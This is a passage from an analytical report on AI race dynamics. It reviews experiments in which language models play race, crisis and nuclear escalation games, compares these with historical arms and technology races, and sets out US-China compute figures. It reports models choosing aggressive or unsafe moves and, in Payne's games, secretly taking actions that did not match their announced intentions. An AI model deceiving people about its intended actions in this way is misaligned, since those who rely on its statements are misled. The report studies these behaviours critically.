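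The players are always truthful about their actions, so there is none of the secret cheating that shaped Gan's model and Intelligence Rising. The designers say the companies divided into national blocs, as players in Intelligence Rising did. But the rules tie each company's values to its country's, and China has only one company, so the Chinese bloc exists from the start.

The simulation's largest gap is that it gives companies no way to make a binding agreement, adopt a safety commitment that others can check, or slow down together. The rules also include no hazard, so buying as much compute as possible endangers no one. The simulation can therefore show how models compete for resources, but not whether they would give up an advantage to avoid a catastrophe.

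### The same race, played by people and by models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-company race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which unsafe development is faster but can make the winner lose everything. Each model played against a copy of itself, which produced 60 records of play per model to compare with records from 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. A researcher could therefore make companies look cautious or reckless just by choosing which model plays them.

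The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk of a setback. This table gives the percentage of moves that were unsafe:

| Model | Maximum risk 10 percent | Maximum risk 60 percent | Maximum risk 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 was more extreme than any of these, almost always playing unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best joint outcome if each player has to make the same move in every round. But Opus 5 did not use the fact that one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe.

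GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its individual games were not especially similar to people's games. A clustering program found 11 common patterns of play in the records of people and models. People used all 11, while 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. Nearly all the games played by the two Claude models fell into two patterns. If one model plays every government or company in a simulation, the results will probably leave out much of the variety among human players.

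People's next moves depended mainly on their rival's last move. In a program trained to predict unsafe moves, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. These shares measure how much the rival's last move helped with prediction and do not establish that it caused the unsafe moves.

A single instruction about the company executive's attitude to risk could change a model's play more than anything in the rules. Pham and colleagues tested six attitudes, from very cautious to very daring. Going from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, the most and least cautious groups differed by only about five points. A simulation that describes Chinese leaders as bold and American ones as careful may therefore largely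 reproduce those descriptions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When such a model makes a sensible-looking move, the choice may have little to do with the payoffs.

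Adding players to the race did not consistently change how often the models played unsafe. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, which is consistent with the title of the human study, but it took more risks when ahead if its instructions described a more daring executive. Pham and colleagues think this reversal is probably a side effect of the rules. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make more of them tend to end up in front.

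### Choosing chip controls in a Taiwan crisis

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison with foreign policy. It tested six language models on four crisis simulations that student teams had played at American universities, using the same briefings and options. One simulation covered the US-China trade war and the tensions over Taiwan. In each round, the player chose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each country.

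The American team's economic options in the first round included restrictions on exports of semiconductor technology:

| Option for the United States | Severity | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction members of the Chinese Communist Party | Low | Students, ChatGPT |
| Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium | Claude, Mistral, Qwen |
| Cut semiconductor technology exports by 10 percent | Medium | Gemini |
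| Cut them by 50 percent | Medium to high | Grok |
| Halt them completely | High | Nobody |

Five of the six language models chose a tougher measure than the students did. But the comparison covers only one choice by one team and one answer from each model, so another class might have chosen differently. The options also leave out inputs that models of export controls would need, such as how much compute China would lose and whether it would build its own chips faster.

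Across all four simulations, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

The design may explain part of the drop. The students discussed the results of round one before choosing again, while each model received a single prompt asking it to choose for every country in both rounds. The models therefore could not respond to what the students had done, and they also never played against each other, so the exercise does not show how one model's choice might provoke another's.

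Even perfect agreement between models and students would only show that models can imitate students. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's wording strongly affected the models' choices.

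### Attack or hold back

Some experiments leave out realistic detail to study one condition at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two players repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The ranking is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, but neither player can retaliate later. An attack therefore resembles a breakthrough that settles an AI race before the other side can respond.

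Chupilkin ran 20 games for each of four models in each of four versions, 320 in all. The baseline has two players who don't know how long the game will last and cannot communicate. The other versions add a third player, tell the players that the game lasts 10 periods, or let them send messages. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack, using Chupilkin's figures:

| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
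|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

The average of 65 percent depends heavily on which models were included. If a second model as aggressive as GPT-5 replaced Sonnet, the average would be 89 percent. More games would not reduce this dependence, because they would only measure the same four models more precisely.

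Chupilkin interprets the rise from 65 to 81 percent as evidence that a third player makes the situation less stable. But some rise would occur even if no player behaved differently, because a single attack ends the game. When two copies of GPT-5 Mini play, 75 percent of games end in an attack, as would happen if each independently attacked half the time. Three such players would produce an attack in 87.5 percent of games, close to the 95 percent that Chupilkin observed. Sonnet's behaviour changed most clearly, from no attacks in 20 games to attacks in 6.

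When the models knew when the game would end, an attack occurred in every case. The standard explanation in game theory is backward induction. In period 10, the last, there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player does better by attacking. If both expect an attack in period 10, they gain nothing by holding back in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period, and some models wrote out this argument in their private notes. They may have learned it from textbooks, so the result is weak evidence that governments would reason the same way.

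Setting an end date for a pause, as Plan A does, could strengthen or weaken a real agreement, depending partly on how long cheating takes to succeed. In Gan's model, a scheduled restart can help because a follower that begins cheating near the end of the pause has too little time to overtake the leader. In Chupilkin's game, a known end is destructive because a late attack succeeds at once.

### What changes when models can talk

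In Chupilkin's experiment, allowing messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 43 percent. The messages included promises, appeals to trust and one proposed rule that players announce attacks a turn in advance. The timing suggests that these messages did not build trust.

The experiment provides little evidence that what the players told each other prevented attacks. A player could read the other's first message only after both had made their first move. By then, 51 of the 80 baseline games had already ended, compared with 33 of the 80 games with messages. Among the games that continued, only one in each group ended in an attack, so almost all of the difference between the groups arose before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the models held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because instructions that mention communication make cooperation seem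 appropriate.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. Four small open models played ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma, chicken and the harmony game, in 19,200 pairings. Players in half of the pairs could send each other a one-sentence message before each round.

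Players switched from one action to the other between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and background story, and less steady in five, all with stories about social life or teams. When the story was about international relations, messages made play steadier in 13 of 16 combinations and less steady in none.

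The share of rounds in which both players cooperated was also 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game. This is a separate result from the steadier play, since a player that races in every round is also perfectly steady.

Without messages, the models behaved strangely enough to limit what these results can show about people. Of the players using the Qwen model, 91.5 percent switched their choice after every round, whereas a player tossing a coin would switch about half the time. The pattern persisted even in the harmony game, where a player always does better by cooperating. No sensible government would alternate between keeping and breaking an agreement every year under those conditions. Messages may have worked partly by interrupting this habit.

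Lorè and colleagues also tested whether a message's meaning mattered by replacing the message while keeping the earlier moves the same. In Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points. When the irrelevant text appeared to come from the partner, it increased switching by 8.2 points. Both the content and its apparent source therefore affected Qwen. In another model, Falcon, irrelevant text had about the same effect as a real message.

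These findings suggest a better test for the company simulation. Its designers could randomly give some groups a working message channel, some a channel that delivers irrelevant text, and some no channel. If prosperity rose only in the groups with a working channel, the content of the messages would be a more convincing explanation.

### Deadlines and goals

The company simulation draws on Payne's games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces an intention and then secretly chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. The options run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Announcements and actions matched about 70 percent of the time. Truthfulness is built into the company simulation, so it excludes the mismatches that models produce when the rules allow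 them.

Over 21 games, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. If models play that way in an AI race, they may be poor tools for exploring agreements in which one side gives up a lead.

The models behaved very differently in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne's games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which may account for some of the change. Researchers could use RAND's Breakwater exercise to look for a similar effect in people who believe that AGI is close.

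The players' goals may matter as much. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few games between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models found peaceful solutions when they could set their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

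League and Dawson ran too few games to be sure of the cause of their result. Their players could also describe any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. Still, the result fits the company simulation, in which changing the score's weights changed how much the companies raced. An instruction to win the AI race would likewise build racing into the game.

### Standing in for decision-makers

None of these experiments provides good evidence that a language model would choose as a government does. The models differ widely, and the comparisons with people more often involve students or online volunteers than officials. The experiments can still show that a conclusion depends on an overlooked detail, such as whether an agreement has an end date. Researchers would then need to find out whether that detail also matters to governments.

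The case for using models as stand-ins for companies is no stronger. Claude's training shapes how it answers users, but Anthropic's decisions also depend on its executives, investors, employees and access to chips. A model playing its own maker mostly shows what it writes when told it is that company. Researchers could test how well a model stands in for its maker by describing a real decision the company faced and comparing the model's answer with what the company did. The decision would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might remember the outcome.

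The evidence bears most directly on the models themselves. Payne reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI to aid judgement in crises, and League and Dawson expect it to inform national security decisions at all levels. If officials ask a model for advice during a dispute over AI, a deadline, a stated goal or a description of a leader's attitude to risk might change the answer. The answer might also depend on which version they use, since a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

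Researchers could also use cheap games between language models to make expensive games between people more useful. They could have models try thousands of versions of an inspection agreement and look for rules that are easy to exploit. They could then give the most promising versions to experienced Chinese and American negotiators, who have too little time to search for obvious loopholes.

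## Earlier technology and arms races compared with the models

Historians and economists have studied real races to build battleships and nuclear weapons, develop disk drives and drugs, and work out the shapes of proteins. Their findings can test four assumptions behind models of an AI race: rivals react to each other, each knows roughly how far along the other is, competition makes them less careful, and a side that falls behind either gives up or tries harder. The history of arms control adds evidence about when restraint lasts.

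### Do rivals react to each other?

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works only if each side adjusts its speed to the other's. The classic mathematical model of arms races also assumes a reaction. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, developed it between the world wars. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes the idea: each country arms in response to the other's weapons (the threat), but the weight of its own weapons (the burden) holds it back. For a country with arms x and a rival with arms y:

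change in x per year = ky − ax + g

Here k is the strength of the reaction, a is the burden, and g covers grievances or ambitions that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

If both countries have k = 0.2, a = 0.3 and g = 10, their arms settle at 100 each, where the threat (20) and the grievance (10) exactly offset the burden (30). If k rises to 0.35 in both countries, arms grow without limit. With k at 0.2, if one country cuts its arms to 80 and holds them there, the other's gradually fall to about 87. The second country therefore matches part of the cut, and it matches more when k is larger.

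The countries in Richardson's arms race equations have no goals and do not calculate. He said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

Lewis Fry Richardson tried his arms race model on the years before the First World War. The combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the annual increases rose almost linearly with the total, as his equations predict. But there are only four increases, and the total doesn't show who was reacting to whom. The pattern could look the same if each alliance's spending had accelerated for domestic reasons.

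Later tests looked at each country separately. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined 12 pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races, using a statistical test of whether one country's spending influences the other's. The two countries' spending was independent in most pairs and connected in the rest, but not in the way Richardson's equations require. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, report that attempts to estimate such models have generally failed. They found a long-run link between Greek and Turkish spending, but it was also not the kind Richardson's equations require. PRIO mentions a better result for India and Pakistan.

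Total spending may be the wrong thing to measure. Aboughoushe, in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, a thesis from 1992, notes that most quantitative studies found domestic forces driving both American and Soviet weapons purchases. The thesis argues that an arms race consists of smaller races between particular weapons, and tests a more elaborate model on counts of nuclear warheads:

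| Warheads | Years | Did the two countries react to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based intercontinental missiles | 1960–71 | Yes, strongly but unequally |
| On submarines | 1972–87 | Yes |
| All strategic warheads | 1967–84 | No sign of it |

A similar problem could arise with AI if two countries react closely to each other's largest training runs while their total computing capacity follows ordinary commercial demand. But the thesis uses weapons and years chosen to fit its theory, which makes a positive result easier to find.

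The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American policy institute, goes further, arguing that the United States did not drive the nuclear arms race and that rivals did not match American restraint. In some cases, it says, the Soviet Union held back after the United States acted, or acted after the United States held back. The institute is arguing against the case for American restraint, so its choice of examples needs checking. If China doesn't react to what the United States does, neither an American pause nor an American sprint would change its pace, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing provokes rivals would lose much of its force.

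A finding that two countries act independently also doesn't show which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever the other does, so a statistician would find no reaction. The statistician would also find none if the countries were stuck in the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, because neither ever holds back long enough to reveal how the other would respond.

### The naval race

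The clearest example of reaction is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to a large battle fleet. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made every earlier one obsolete, including Britain's own. That reduced the value of Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908, Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. Britain's Liberal government had hoped to order four in 1909 but ordered eight.

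Fear played a large part in that decision. British ministers worried that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Germany actually had nine by then. One source of the alarm was the head of a British arms company that stood to gain from larger orders.

In 1912, Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead in dreadnoughts and build two for every extra one Germany built. Germany was already moving money to its army. When war began in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17 or 18.

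Germany's retreat fits the patent-race models in which a laggard gives up because the leader can answer every move. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model less well, because a laggard in that model saves nothing by quitting, whereas quitting freed money Germany needed for soldiers. The race also slowed without an agreement, as attempts to negotiate one had failed in 1912.

An American lead in AI might not discourage China in the same way. A battleship had one customer, the government, and earned nothing, whereas an AI company can sell a second-best model and so may have good commercial reasons to continue long after it has lost hope of leading. AI models can also be copied faster than dreadnoughts, which took two or three years to build even when a country knew how.

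### What rivals knew about each other

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned how little the Germans had achieved.

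The American project continued, and by then it employed more than 100,000 people. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because Germany was no longer a threat. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

This is hard to explain with models in which a country's only reason to race is its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's model, a state that mainly wants to survive gains nothing by racing against one that has stopped. In 1944, the United States was still at war with Japan, some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had already spent most of the Manhattan Project's eventual $2 billion budget. A country that starts an AI project because it fears a rival could likewise find other reasons to finish it.

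American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949, US intelligence thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet scientists had copied the American design using details supplied by spies, which supports models that give the follower a large benefit from diffusion. The four-year American monopoly also did not produce lasting dominance, as Mateusz would expect, though a few dozen early bombs are a weak comparison for an AI that could improve itself.

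The "missile gap" shows how large such errors can become. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and put the first satellite into orbit. American intelligence began to predict a big Soviet lead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives several of the estimates in this table, and US government documents give the rest:

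| Estimate or count | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Figure that analysts used before September 1961 | 140 to 200 |
| Figure the president heard in early September was "probably too high" | 50 to 100 |
| New estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Launchers ever deployed for the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6 | 4 |
| Estimate of operational launchers, October 1963 | 105 to 120 |

The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), later published by the US State Department, attributed the sharp cut to new information. A later estimate in the same collection gives the count of four SS-6 launchers, all at one complex. Excluding test launchers, the highest early figure was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. Even the corrected estimate was several times too high.

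A CIA history (1975) attributes the inaccurate US estimates of Soviet ICBMs to an "information gap" that spies, intercepted communications and photography closed in late 1961. Missing information was only part of the cause. British analysts started from different assumptions and so made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence.

The way people compared the two countries made matters worse. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap came from comparing the number of missiles America planned to build with an estimate of how many the Soviet Union would have in future. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft briefing paper, says the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet rockets and satellites made on everyone, including the estimators, and the public comparisons that followed. The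 agency was defending its own record, but the point about comparing a plan with an estimate is sound and applies equally to forecasts of how many chips China could make.

Armstrong and colleagues find that races are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Their model assumes that each team knows the true range of capabilities its rivals might have. The missile gap seems to contradict their finding, but American officials believed in a range for the Soviet Union that was far too high. That kind of error makes a country race to match capabilities its rival doesn't have.

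Good monitoring removed one reason for the arms race by showing that the Soviet Union was behind, but the rivalry provided other reasons to continue. By 1967, the United States had deployed 1,054 ICBMs, and the Soviet Union passed that number within a few years.

A 35-fold error is unlikely for released AI models, because anyone can test them. It is more plausible for models that a company or government keeps secret, or for a stock of smuggled chips.

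### Does competition lower care?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors cut safety to get ahead. The best evidence that real competitors cut corners comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of nearly every such discovery. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how interesting the protein is. It also records when scientists collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure.

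Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein had been to researchers before its structure was solved. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure, using the protein's known characteristics, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The main sample contains 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories.

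Tempting proteins could also be harder to map, which would lower the quality of their structures even without racing. Hill and Stein therefore looked at another 4,219 structures from "structural genomics" groups. Governments fund these groups to map as many proteins as possible, and the groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they care less about being first. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality, quality should fall just as steeply for these groups.

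| Tempting proteins compared with unattractive ones | Ordinary laboratories | Difference from the trend in structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two teams were racing at the end | 3.8 percentage points higher (from about 6 percent) | Not estimated |
| Time from data to finished structure | About 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

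If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Adjusting for the size of the protein hardly changes the results. The drop in quality also appears when Hill and Stein compare projects by the same lead scientist, though the difference in speed is then no longer statistically significant.

Structures that ended in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost identical (only 0.018 standard deviations lower), which does not fit the pattern. Hill and Stein explain that observed races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists feared, and that this noise hides the effect. They instead use the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species, and find that competition has a large effect on both speed and quality.

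Noise alone doesn't fully explain this, though. It should shrink both effects by about the same proportion, but in the simple comparison the effect on speed is 12 times smaller and the effect on quality is almost 400 times smaller. Perhaps the teams that win close races are unusually skilled, which would make up for their haste. Or human proteins may be harder to solve well for reasons unrelated to competition.

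A survey experiment supports the claim that competition is the cause. Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists imagined facing on a project. Those who imagined more competition said they would work faster and run fewer checks. The experiment did not test whether they actually would.

The reward for winning these races is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. So competition may reduce care even when the winner gets far less than everything, or, in Roussel and colleagues' terms, when W is not close to 1.

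But the effect sizes can't be carried over to AI. A poor protein structure does its makers little harm, and other scientists can redo the work. Later teams did repair most of the lost quality, and Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair an AI catastrophe, so developers who believe in the danger have a much stronger reason to be careful. The structural genomics groups also finished their structures about a year sooner than other scientists, at slightly higher average quality. Most of that difference is because they chose simpler proteins and seldom wrote papers, but it is a reminder that scientists can work fast without competing.

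The race to the Moon is a contrary case. In January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts during a test of the Apollo spacecraft, and NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned it. In April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz capsule crashed, and the Soviet Union waited 18 months before its next crewed flight. Both countries paused crewed flights in the middle of the race without an agreement. However, each was responding to its own disaster, which resembles the private setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment more than a shared catastrophe. Both also paused only after the accidents, having gone ahead with the faults that caused them.

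### Falling behind

Economists have few detailed records of innovation races, and one of the best comes from the disk drive industry. Manufacturers competed to store more data on a disk, so researchers can measure who led each year. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after accounting for their finances and technological opportunities. This contradicts the patent-race models in which a laggard gives up. It better fits models like the one in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), where a firm that is behind may work harder to catch up.

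The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own computers or faced many new entrants. Lerner expected rivals to matter less in these conditions, so the result makes it more likely that firms were responding to one another.

The leader may also have slowed down for its own reasons. The economist Igami studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms hesitated to launch new kinds of drive because these would take sales from their old ones. This concern accounted for at least 51 percent of their delay behind new entrants, although they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* adds that leaders kept their position in mature generations of drives. Laggards had their best chance when the technology changed, as Germany did after *Dreadnought*.

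Gan's model includes neither reason for leapfrogging, because the follower's own research is weak and it catches up mainly by copying. A Chinese company that found a new method might pass the American leader without catching up first. But an American AI company loses less by replacing its old product than a disk-drive maker does, because the new AI model can run on the same chips.

Drug research is less like the competition in the models. *Racing to Invest?*, by Cockburn and Henderson, uses internal records of individual research programmes at 10 large drug companies to test whether a winner-takes-all contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone spends too much on research. If it does, a company should raise its spending when a rival does. But spending was only weakly correlated between companies once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for events that affected them all, such as a scientific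 discovery.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. In a pure race, a rival's success leaves fewer prizes to win, but here it apparently gave other companies something to build on. This is another example of diffusion, and it suggests that being first may be worth less if the loser can use the winner's discoveries. Raising B, the second country's payoff, has the same effect in RAND's model. Cockburn and Henderson warn that their results don't rule out strategic behaviour, since theorists can build a model of rivalry that produces almost any pattern of spending.

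Neither industry had one final prize. A disk-drive maker could fall behind one year and lead the next, and drug companies compete to treat many diseases at once. Most models of an AI race assume a finish line, after which the winner has a lasting advantage, but there is no agreement on where that line is or whether it exists. If AI turns out to be a series of product generations, the evidence from disk drives suggests persistent competition with changes of leader. But if there is a finish line, these industries offer little evidence about how countries would behave close to it.

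### When restraint could be checked

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors, so each country used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them.

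This was possible because the negotiators limited things that satellites could count. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build, as are the kind of radars that a national missile defence needs. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. It was still unfinished when the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. In Gan's terms, the response window was years long, so even slow detection was enough.

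The interim agreement limited launchers, which were visible, but not warheads, and both countries began to put several warheads on each missile. By 1975, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles that could each carry three warheads, so 550 launchers could threaten 1,650 targets. A limit on chips or data centres could fail in the same way if better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. Inspectors can also see a data centre from space without knowing whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

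The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, had no means of verification. The Soviet Union joined it, then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

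President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which Moscow wanted to be ahead of a rival that had stopped. But some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and a state with that belief would also arm in a trust dilemma, so Soviet behaviour alone can't show which dilemma it was. Either way, the promise failed under conditions in which Gan's model predicts failure. A weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and the chance of discovery was too low to deter anyone. AI research is closer to biological weapons than to missile silos in how hard it is to monitor, unless an agreement controls the large quantities of chips it needs.

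Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In exchange, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

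That record supports the models in which sharing the prize makes restraint stable, including those by Tan and by Roussel and colleagues. It doesn't prove them right, because many countries also had American or Soviet security guarantees, and others never wanted the bomb. Technology offered for peaceful purposes can also help a weapons programme. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

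The NPT is also a poor guide to what China would accept. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons weren't competing with the United States for leadership. China was competing for leadership, tested its own bomb in 1964, and joined the treaty only in 1992, as one of the five powers allowed to keep their weapons. This history fits well with Salib's claim that China will refuse a permanent second place. A treaty like the NPT might work better between the two leading countries and everyone else than between those two countries themselves.

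All three agreements also dealt with weapons that governments owned and could dismantle without the consent of private investors. An AI agreement would restrict private companies that depend on the affected chips and models for revenue, which would give them strong reason to lobby against it.

### Races that never started

The historical record makes racing look more normal than it is. Rivals that saw a chance to race but ignored it, or quietly decided against it, leave fewer documents and attract fewer historians than those that raced.

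The distortion can be large. If 20 of 100 rivalries became races, and historians studied 90 percent of the races and 10 percent of the rest, their books would cover 18 races and 8 cases of restraint. A reader would conclude that rivals race 69 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. Majeski and Jones's result suggests a more basic problem, because most of the pairs they studied were famous as arms races but showed no sign of interaction.

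The bias can also run the other way for treaties, because governments sign agreements most readily when they give up little. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because the United States already had nuclear ones, and the missile defences limited by treaty in 1972 were expensive and easy to overwhelm. Neither example shows that two rivals would agree to stop developing a technology they both consider the key to future power, which would be much harder.

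A better sample would start with every opportunity to race, regardless of the outcome. Hill and Stein's sample comes close because the Protein Data Bank includes proteins that attract little interest as well as prominent ones. Only about 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a late-stage race. But the data bank has no record of teams that gave up before submitting a structure. For AI, the missing cases would be systems that companies and governments considered building and then dropped, which they seldom announce.

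## The record of US-China competition compared with the models

The current contest is a more direct test of the models than the histories of battleships or disk drives, although it isn't over and both sides keep much of their work secret. By early December 2026, the United States was well ahead in company spending and had better chips and AI models. China was adding electricity supply very quickly, and developers downloaded Chinese open models more than American ones.

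### Where the two countries stand

Chan's testimony of April 2026 gives these figures:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending | $650 billion planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $53 billion planned over three years by Alibaba |
| AI chips | Data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips | 750,000 chips expected from Huawei in 2026 and 500,000 from Cambricon, each weaker than Nvidia's best |
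| Electricity | Data centres forecast to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 | Over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity added in 2025 |
| Open models | Behind in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Ahead |

Estimates of the American lead in compute vary widely. The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold lead in all the chips each country had in 2024, whereas the Institute for Progress estimates a lead of 21 to 49 times in one year's new chips, with no exports or smuggling. These figures measure different things, so both could be right.

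Other ways of counting can put China ahead. In a made-up example, America has 2 million chips with a performance of 10 each, and China has 3 million with a performance of 1 each. China leads by 3 to 2 in chips, but America leads by almost 7 to 1 in computing power. If Chinese companies also rent 200,000 of the better chips in Malaysia, the American lead in usable compute falls to 4 to 1. Including ordinary servers would change the ratio again.

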